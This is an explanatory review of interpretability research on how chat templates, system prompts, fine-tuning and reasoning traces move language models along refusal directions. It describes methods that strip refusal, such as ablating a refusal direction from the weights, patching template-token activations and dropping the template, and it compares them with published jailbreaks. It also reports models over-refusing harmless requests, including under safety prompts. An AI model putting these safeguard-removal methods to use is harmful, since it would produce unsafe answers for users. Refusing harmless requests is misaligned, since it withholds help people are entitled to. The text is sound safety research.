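# How formats, roles and conversation structure move language models along refusal-related directions

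## What does it mean for context to move a model along a refusal direction?

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer users in conversation and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers study refusal both in the text the model writes and in its internal computations. While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers. In many models, the lists for requests it will refuse differ in a consistent way from the lists for requests it will answer. Researchers call this difference a refusal direction.

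Context is everything the model receives along with a request. Software adds labels showing who is speaking and usually a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The context may also include earlier messages, an image, descriptions of tools, or instructions to answer in a certain format. Changing the context without changing the request can change whether the model refuses. One proposed explanation is that the context shifts the model's internal numbers along the refusal direction.

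### A request as the model receives it

A language model reads the developer's and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat template marks who is speaking with a fixed pattern of special tokens that the model saw throughout its chat training.

The prompt guide for Meta's *Llama 3.1* has a short example in which a user asks for the capital of France. The sequence starts with a marker for the beginning of the text. Next comes a header, which consists of an opening marker, the word "system" and a closing marker, and then the system prompt: two dates and a line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. An end-of-turn marker closes that message. A second header carries the word "user", and the question follows it. The last six tokens of the input are these:

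| Position, counted from the end | Token |
|---|---|
| −6 | the question mark that ends the request |
| −5 | the end-of-turn marker |
| −4 | the marker that opens a header |
| −3 | the word "assistant" |
| −2 | the marker that closes the header |
| −1 | a blank line |

The model writes the first word of its answer after the blank line. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) calls the last position before the answer the decision position. The user typed nothing after position −6, so the model begins its reply from a template token.

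For every token, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a vector called the residual stream, which typically has several thousand numbers. It starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds to it, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Because attention cannot use later tokens, the hidden state at the question mark can carry information about the system prompt and the question but not about the header that follows. The hidden state at the decision position can draw on the whole input.

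### Computing a direction and testing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set the pattern that most later studies follow. Pick a layer and a position. Collect the hidden states there for a set of requests that the model refuses and a set that it answers, average each set, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

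Dividing *r* by its length gives a vector of length 1, $\hat r$, with the same direction. The projection of a hidden state *h* onto $\hat r$ is a single number, $\hat r \cdot h$, that measures how far the state lies along that direction. To compute it, we multiply the matching coordinates of the two vectors and add the products.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the mean state is (4, 5) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request sent alone has the state (2, 6), so its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Adding a long system prompt before the same request changes the state to (4, 2) and the projection to 4, a drift of −2. The state moved about 4.5 units in total, mostly at right angles to the refusal direction, and the projection does not measure that part of the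 movement.

Some papers instead report the cosine, which is the projection divided by the length of the state. In this example, the projection falls by a third while the cosine falls only from 0.95 to 0.89, so results in the two measures are not directly comparable.

A projection that differs between refused and answered requests could still be a by-product of refusal with no influence on it. Researchers test for influence by interfering with the computation. Ablation removes the component along the direction, and steering adds some of it:

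$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat r$$

Here α sets the steering strength. Ablating the state (2, 6) gives (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is zero. Steering the mean answered state (1, 1) with α = 5 gives (4, 5), the mean refused state. If ablation makes a model stop refusing and steering makes it refuse harmless requests, the direction causally affects refusal. Patching is a related test that needs no direction. The researcher runs the same request with and without a context, then replaces one hidden state in the run with the context with its counterpart from the other run. If the model's refusal behavior returns to what it was without the context, that state carried the context's effect.

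Arditi and colleagues applied ablation and steering to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between their mean activations at every layer and every template token after the request, giving 160 candidate directions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Using separate validation requests, they considered only candidates that induced refusal when added and whose ablation left the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged, then chose the one whose ablation lowered refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just block the words that usually open a refusal. The chosen direction came from the decision position in nine of the 13 models, and from the end-of-turn marker, at position −5, in both Llama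 3 models.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the refusal direction was ablated at every layer and position, refusals dropped and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Building the ablation into the weights barely changed most scores on general tests (Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on the knowledge test MMLU). But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell in every model.

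After the weight edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. The edited Qwen 7B hardly reacted to its own minimal system prompt or to Llama 2's. So in Llama 2, at least, context could still reduce harmful answers after the edit removed the direction, and some of its effect must not depend on that direction.

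Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as well as refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studies a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that reasons before it answers, reports that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering.

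### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the input

The direction's meaning is in doubt because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The models refused almost all of the harmful requests and answered almost all of the harmless ones, so the difference of means mixes harm with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares refused requests with those that were not refused, as the formula above does. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

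Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a chat model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They had noticed that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, and they suspected that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole input. At each position, they formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones, then looked at where the collected requests fell relative to these clusters.

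When the model answered a harmful request, its representation of that request was closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of answered requests at the end of the input. Similarly, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests at the end of the request and to refused requests at the end of the input. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found that requests were grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the request.

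Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal counts can't be used to distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the request and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model replies "No" for a request about baking a cake. Steering along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

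A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. They largely agreed, and replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words that models have learned to refuse with. This fits another of their examples, in which the request is harmful and the correct reply is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction produced "No" there too, although taken literally that would mean the request is safe.

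*HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method based on the two directions, reports the same structure in five model families. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines further training on harmless data, which can weaken refusal. In every retrained model, a linear readout of harm taken at the request still fully separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A readout taken at the last template token separated them less well than before, and the decline was larger in models that had become more willing to answer harmful requests (rank correlation −0.87).

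I would not lean on the harm direction too heavily, though.

A request's projection depends heavily on its final token, which may be just a punctuation mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that this token explained the harm projections in 71 of 75 training runs. Projections from identically trained models still correlated at 0.74 after the average for each final token was subtracted, so the direction also picks up something besides the ending. How separate the harm and refusal directions look also depends on which token positions they are taken from. Zhao and colleagues took the two directions from different tokens, while Rodríguez and colleagues took both from the decision position and found them closely aligned, with cosines at 76 to 97% of the highest value their data allowed.

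### Three ways for context to lower refusal

A model may refuse a harmful request in plain chat but answer it in another context. The simplest explanation is drift: the refusal direction stays fixed, and the context moves the hidden state along it, away from refusal. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this account for movement towards refusal. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, they found that safety prompts push all requests towards higher refusal without clearly improving a model's recognition of harm. The best evidence for drift comes from an intervention by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026). In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, they measured how an attached image changes one model's hidden state. Adding that change to requests without an image raised refusals by 21 percentage points, and removing it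 from requests with an image lowered them by 17. A random change of the same size did neither.

Context can also change how often a model refuses at a given harm projection, without changing the projection itself. The harm threshold is the projection on the harm direction at which the refusal rate crosses 50%. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated this threshold for eight models, in chat and with tools. The threshold was higher with tools, so a model with tools refused less at the same harm projection. In five of the eight models, every harmful request in the data had a projection above the chat threshold.

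Rotation is the awkward case because it undermines the measurement. In the invented example, suppose a new context changes the mean state to (5, 1) for refused requests and (1, 4) for answered ones. The two means are still 5 units apart, but both project to exactly 3.8 on the old direction (0.6, 0.8). A researcher who kept using the old direction would conclude that the model no longer distinguished the two groups, when the direction separating them had rotated by 90 degrees.

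In real models, a direction seems to rotate only partly when the context changes. Rodríguez and colleagues found cosines of 0.22 to 0.71 between the harm directions for chat and tool use, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 between two estimates within one setting. The chat direction still ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Outside refusal, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes cases in which a model represents information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual later. It also reports that steering along the same direction has different effects at different points in a conversation.

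More than one of these accounts can correctly describe the same result. If a context leaves the harm projection unchanged but lowers the refusal projection at the decision position, one study will report a higher harm threshold and another will report drift. Rotation can also look like a higher threshold or drift when researchers fit the direction in one context and apply it in another. A claim about context therefore has to specify the direction, the position where researchers read it, and the context where they fitted it.

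### Sensitivity and criterion

Refusal rates alone can answer a simpler question, whether a context makes a model better at telling harmful from harmless requests or just readier to refuse. The method comes from signal detection theory, which models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones that it refuses. Then

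$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The sensitivity *d'* is the distance between the evidence for harmful and for harmless requests, in units of their spread. The criterion *c*, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains it, is the place of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more of everything.

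A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has a *d'* of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a *c* of 0. A new system prompt raises the two rates to 97% and 26%. The *z* values are now 1.88 and −0.64, which gives a *d'* of 2.52 and a *c* of −0.62. The model separates harmful from harmless requests no better than before, but it is more ready to refuse both. Anyone who tested only harmful requests would report a safety gain of seven points. If the prompt had instead changed the rates to 97% and 3%, *d'* would have risen to 3.76 and *c* would have stayed at 0.

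In real cases, the criterion seldom shifts alone. Adding a blank image raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model tested by Zhang and colleagues, from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. Its criterion fell by 0.73, but its sensitivity also fell, from about 1.5 to 1.2.

The formulas assume that the evidence for both kinds of request follows normal curves of equal spread. They also fail when a refusal rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With this correction, a model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests gets a *z* of 2.58, and one that refuses all of 1,000 gets 3.29. For models that make almost no errors, *d'* therefore depends partly on the size of the test.

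Researchers also can't tell from *c* alone why it changed. The criterion measures the threshold's position relative to the two groups of requests, so it falls by the same amount whether the threshold drops or both groups move up the refusal direction together. Distinguishing a moved threshold from this drift requires hidden states, which outside researchers can generally read only in open-weight models.

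## How much does refusal depend on the chat template?

The template tokens after a request are a plausible place for a refusal to form. They are the same in every conversation, so the model can learn to run a fixed computation there. They come last, so they can attend to the whole request, unlike the markers before it. They also have little meaning of their own that could interfere with this computation.

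If refusal does form there, a developer who changes the template, or trains a model further in it, could weaken refusal without meaning to.

### Tracing the decision through the template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested this idea on six open-weight chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, and looked first at attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights determine how much information it brings in from each. For every head, Leong and colleagues added up the weights that the decision position gave to a region *R*, either the request or the template tokens after it. They then compared the averages for the two kinds of request:

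$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

In Llama 3 8B, the average attention head's attention to the request was 0.05 lower when the request was harmful, and its attention to the template was 0.045 higher. In one head, attention shifted from the noun "tea" in a harmless request to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one. In Llama 2 7B, the average head's attention to the request fell by 0.18, but most of that went to the first token of the input, which often absorbs the attention of heads that are contributing little.

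Attention weights show where information could come from but not whether it affects the outcome, so Leong and colleagues next used patching. They ran a harmful request and overwrote what the heads took from one region, either the template or the request, with the values from the paired harmless request, leaving the other region unchanged. They measured compliance by projecting the final hidden state onto the direction from harmful to harmless requests. Overwriting the template region in a few heads changed this projection substantially. Overwriting the request had much less effect, and in most models a wide gap between the two effects remained however many heads they patched.

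The request still matters. The template tokens had taken in information from it before the researchers replaced its values, and the patch left that information in place. The experiment compares two routes from the request to the decision position, one direct and one through the template, and most of the harm signal travels through the template.

Leong and colleagues then kept the template patch in place while the models wrote whole answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests. The models complied about as often as they did under three published attacks, and sometimes more often. The patch outperformed those attacks most clearly on the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the attacks best. A few of the patched replies began with words that seemed to come from the harmless request. The template tokens therefore probably hold a general summary of the request as well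 as a harm signal, and the patch replaced both.

In Llama 3 8B, successful attacks kept the harm signal low at every template token. When an attack failed, the signal also started low but rose sharply in the middle layers.

A possible remedy is to keep checking for harm after the answer has begun. Leong and colleagues found that a harm direction from the template tokens also distinguishes harmful from harmless answers while the model is writing them. They used it to monitor and steer the hidden state $h_i$ at each token of the answer:

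$$h_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} h_i + \alpha d & \text{if } h_i \cdot d > \lambda \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is the harm direction from one layer and one template position, α is again the steering strength, and the threshold λ lies midway between the average values for harmful and harmless answers. The method intervenes only when the answer looks harmful, steering the model towards refusal. Against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, it cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama 3 8B.

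Leong and colleagues call this method a proof of concept. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still depends on the template as much as before. They tested the method only against attacks, so its effect on how often the model refuses harmless requests is unknown.

### Training in one template and testing in another

The template also affects how much refusal weakens when developers fine-tune a chat model (train it further) on harmless data. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on grade-school maths problems in five templates and testing each resulting model in all five with 400 harmful requests.

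When training and testing both used the plain chat template, the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 2.75% before training to 11% after. When the template included a safety prompt in both, the share rose from 0% to 18.1%. But when the safety prompt was added only at test time, the share after training was 1.1%, and the model still solved 30.0% of the maths problems, compared with 33.5% for the model that had the prompt in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a proprietary model, showed a similar pattern, with 4.5% harmful answers against 27%.

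Lyu and colleagues recommend this combination but say they do not understand why it works. Using different templates for training and testing does not by itself prevent harmful answers. The model trained with the plain chat template gave harmful answers to 20.5% of requests when the test template added a different set of instructions, and to about 34% when the test template lacked the chat markers.

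Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, asked the same question about distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Their students were already safety-trained chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and each learned from a larger model of its own family. The training data were about 11,400 ordinary instructions with answers, and the loss gave equal weight to the reference answer and the teacher's probabilities:

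$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

One version of the data used each model family's own chat template. The other used plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response" and no special tokens. The safety tests used each student's usual chat template, so the training format was the only difference. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the students answered on HarmBench and on a second set, SORRY-Bench.

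| Student | HarmBench: original | After plain text | After chat template | SORRY-Bench: original | After plain text | After chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Distillation weakened refusal more with the chat template than without it in every row. For Llama on HarmBench, the rise was 27.6 points with the template and 17.6 without it.

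The second of those figures seems to depend on the distillation loss. With two other losses, the plain-text Llama student ended at about 12.5%, almost exactly where it started, while the chat-template student still rose to about 26.5%. An equal mix of the two formats gave 23.1%, which is below the earlier figure for plain text alone, although Budathoki and colleagues write that mixing never gives a lower result than plain text.

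Budathoki and colleagues also tried giving the chat template to only the teacher or only the student. Either way, Llama's HarmBench rate stayed within 1.3 points of the original. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but based on these numbers, most of the damage seems to require the template on both sides.

A simpler explanation is that plain-text training changed the students less when they were back in the chat template. There, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions gained 4.9 points on a measure of overlap with reference answers after plain-text training, compared with 9.2 after chat-template training. Gemma's gained 1.3 and 7.8. Budathoki and colleagues reply that the plain-text Llama student was less useful than a Llama fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher, yet answered more harmful requests (29.8% against 22.5%). Their reply depends on the 29.8%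 result, which was not reproduced when students were trained with the other losses.

Testing in both formats suggests that plain-text training did weaken Gemma's refusal, but mostly in plain text. The Gemma student trained in plain text answered 14.3% of HarmBench requests in the chat template and 34.8% in plain text. In plain text, the original model answered 17.8% and the student trained in the chat template answered 27.6%. The chat-template students were less safe than the original models in both formats and on both sets of requests.

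Budathoki and colleagues also compared the refusal direction, which they computed from harmful and harmless requests, before and after distillation. After plain-text distillation, its cosine with the original direction was 0.97 to 0.99. After distillation in the chat template, the cosine was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama, and the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the student's own direction shrank by 52%, 30% and 9% respectively.

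The harmless requests came from the same collection as the training data, so part of this rotation may come from training on that kind of request. Refusal can also change when the direction is stable. Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points after plain-text distillation, while its direction hardly moved. Adding the original direction back to the plain-text students reduced harmful answers in all three model families, but that test used only 40 requests.

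Training in the chat template may do more damage because every training answer then starts from the same token as a refusal. The harm readout declined at that token in the 138 fine-tuned models of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. The readout kept a median of 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held up. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while the harmless ones stayed where they were.

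Some of the change at this token is not specific to safety, since a readout of whether the request was long or short also lost separation there. That readout kept 58% of its separation in models whose refusal had weakened and 72% in the others. The harm readout followed refusal much more closely.

### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, closes it with a few fixed tokens, and then answers. These tokens are a second piece of template.

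Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear classifier on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones, using the last layer's hidden state at the final token. They then used it to compute a refusal score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several models that often answer harmful requests, the score rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then dropped sharply at the final tokens. Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on the safety tests, showed little or no drop.

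The classifier's training examples confound harm with refusal, so its high score during the reasoning may mean that the model represents the request as harmful rather than that it was about to refuse. This would resemble the split in ordinary chat models, which represent harm at the request tokens and refusal at the template tokens.

The safer models have the closing tokens too, so the tokens can't be the whole cause. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing tokens early, the drop shrank and the models refused more. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the later layers, that push the refusal score down at those tokens. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They warn that switching off heads can harm other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for the missing heads.

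As a more practical repair, they fine-tuned two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 700 safety examples. They chose these from a set of 40,000 as the ones on which the refusal score dropped most between the reasoning and the answer. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced it further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by about two points, compared with one point or less for the 700.

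The outcome can be settled before or after the sharp drop. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four reasoning models write five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less in whether they refused than answers from different chains. For requests where the chain made the difference, they regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. The first sentence often fixed the outcome in the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, while the outcome formed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules.

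Yin and colleagues found the drop at the closing tokens in that same DeepSeek distillation, so for some requests the drop may only be a consequence of the first sentence. The tokens right after the request also seem to matter less in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a refusal direction taken from those tokens, the models answered harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models that answer immediately. Ablation also typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

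### Particular tokens or unfamiliar input?

Deleting parts of the template seems the most direct way to test whether refusal depends on them. Budathoki and colleagues also did this, and their results are clearest for the original models, before any distillation. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that these models answered.

| Original model | Full template | No boundary markers | No role labels | No template |
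|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

Qwen answered more harmful requests without role labels than without any template. This doesn't fit the idea that each part of the template contributes some safety, although Llama's row could support it. A template with pieces missing is also a sequence that chat training probably never included, so we can't tell from these deletions whether refusal depended on the missing token or the odd input disrupted it.

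In the Llama student distilled in the chat template, removing either the boundary markers or the role labels instead lowered the HarmBench rate from 39.8% to about 25%. Some of the damage from training evidently depended on the template being intact.

Deleting the template can also distort safety scores. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 4 31B in which bypassing the template made the output degenerate, and automatic judges scored that output as unsafe. Counting refusal phrases was even less reliable. It gave a template effect of 52.5 points, three to six times the judges' estimates, because garbled text contains no refusal phrases and so counts as compliance.

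Substituting another family's template is a fairer test, since the input still looks like a conversation. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to half of 520 harmful requests without template tokens, but to at most 1.5% in either of two foreign templates. For Llama 3, then, having some conversation format mattered far more than having its own special tokens. Mistral 7B gave fewer harmful answers in the foreign templates than in its own, but Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 37.9% of requests in a foreign template and 3.7% in its own.

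The patching by Leong and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that refusal relies on the template itself, because the input was complete and familiar. It is not entirely free of the same worry, since a patched run combines internal values that would never occur together. However, it supports reliance on the positions between the request and the answer, whichever tokens fill them. In a small check on Gemma 2 2B, they ended a harmful request with a quotation mark, and in the middle layers the mark carried the harm signal much as the template tokens do.

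## What does a system prompt change?

The template tokens after a request are fixed, but a developer can put anything in the system prompt before it. Many developers use it for a safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid harm and refuse dangerous requests. Such a prompt could help the model detect harm it would otherwise miss, which would raise its sensitivity, *d'*, or it could just make the model refuse more readily, which would lower its criterion, *c*. Most of the evidence suggests that safety prompts lower the criterion.

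### Seventy-two prompts for the same requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the most direct test. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority. "Refuse" prompts put preventing harm first and "Answer" prompts put direct help first, while others told the model to ask about unclear requests, rely on evidence or offer a safe alternative. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague Refuse prompt only tells the model to put safety first, an explicit one describes what to refuse, and the clearest also explains what to do in doubtful cases. They wrote three versions of each family at each level, for a total of 72 prompts.

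Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests under every prompt. The 600 harmful requests came from HarmBench and XSTest. The 250 harmless ones came from XSTest and resemble harmful requests. Three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) got only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. The table gives each factor's partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation it explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

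| Factor | Sensitivity (*d'*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Differences between models explained the most variation in both the criterion and sensitivity. Prompt family explained far more of the variation in the criterion than in sensitivity, and the gap was larger among the ten open-weight models alone (0.360 against 0.063). The average criterion was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts, and it was lower under Refuse prompts for all 13 models. At these averages, a model with the study's typical sensitivity (*d'* of about 2.4) would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under a Refuse prompt, compared with 74% and 4% under an Answer prompt.

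Spelling out the rules in a safety prompt made the models refuse more on average, without making them better at choosing what to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while sensitivity barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

Prompt family had some effect on sensitivity. Answer prompts gave a *d'* of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for Evidence prompts and 2.28 for Clarify prompts. The largest gap, 0.21, moves each of the two refusal rates by only about 0.1 on the *z* scale, because a change in *d'* is split between them. The gap of 0.25 in the criterion, *c*, moves both rates by the full 0.25. The differences in *d'* also varied in direction from model to model.

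Part of the lower *d'* under Clarify prompts may come from the scoring. Only outright refusals counted as refusals, and Clarify prompts raised the share of answers that asked the user a question from 32.3% to 47.4% across the whole study. A model that answers a harmful request with a question may well have recognised the harm, but it is scored as if it hadn't. The automated judge that labelled the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the answers themselves. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) and poor for answers that offered a safe alternative (5 of 27). The judge labelled six of those 27 as refusals.

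The results for the proprietary models show little more than the direction of the effect. Only 28 requests were common to all 13 models, and eight of those were harmful, so each harmful request accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the harmful refusal rate. The study also measured only behaviour, so it can't show why the criterion changed.

### What safety prompts do to hidden states

The classic evidence from model internals dates from 2024 and concerns models that are now old. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues asked whether models without a safety prompt answer some harmful requests because they fail to recognise the harm, or whether they recognise it and answer anyway.

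The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of "How to" questions, each with a harmful and a harmless question that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. They gave each question to eight chat models with 7 billion parameters, both alone and with each of three safety prompts. From each model, they took the top layer's hidden state at the decision position and reduced it to the two dimensions along which the states varied most. They then fitted one boundary between harmful and harmless questions and another between questions that the model tended to refuse and those it tended to answer.

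A straight line largely separated harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt. Together with the shift of both groups towards refusal, this supports the second explanation. But part of that shift comes from the method. The refusal boundary was fitted to states with and without safety prompts. Because the prompts raised refusals, the fit would tend to put prompted states on the high-refusal side.

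The effect on behaviour varied widely. The table shows five of the eight models, with no system prompt and with Llama 2's official safety prompt. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model gave the wrong kind of reply in 20 sampled answers.

| Model | Harmful answered: no prompt | Harmful answered: safety prompt | Harmless refused: no prompt | Harmless refused: safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
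| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Llama 2 already refused every harmful question, so the prompt could only add false refusals. For Orca 2, a shift in the criterion alone explains the results as well as a large improvement in telling harmful questions from harmless ones does. With the prompt, its refusal rates imply a *d'* of about 3.8. If its *d'* had also been 3.8 without the prompt, it would have refused about one harmless question in 20,000, and a test with 100 harmless questions would have shown no refusals. So a safety prompt that moves only the criterion can still make a model refuse many more harmful questions while adding few false refusals, provided the model refused far too rarely before.

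In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each layer's hidden states with and without a system prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 when the tokens' hidden states stand in the same relation to one another in both cases. In the 14 smaller models, safety prompts pushed the score below 0.95 in an average of 7.3% of layers, compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts and 50.3% for persona instructions. Yet a linear readout of the change in hidden state identified the type of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that a model "sees" a safety instruction but doesn't deeply act on it.

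I don't think CKA can support that. It subtracts the average state before comparing, so a prompt that moved every token equally far along the refusal direction would get a perfect score of 1. That is close to the movement Zheng and colleagues describe. CKA also ignores the direction of a change. A prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same profile across layers as the safety prompts did (correlation 0.997), which could mean the two kinds of prompt move the state equally far in opposite directions. The 100 test queries were also general ones, so a safety instruction had little to apply to. The results are compatible with drift along a refusal direction, but they aren't a test of it.

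### What an operator gains and pays

An operator (the company or person who deploys a model in a product) usually can't change the model's sensitivity. If a safety prompt shifts only the criterion, any increase in refusals of harmful requests comes with some increase in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The size of that second increase depends on where the model started.

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tests a long system prompt that tells Qwen3.5-27B how to refuse supportively in five areas, including self-harm and weapons, and tells it to treat educational questions as harmless. The paper compares this prompt on XSTest with no system prompt and with the one-line prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates.

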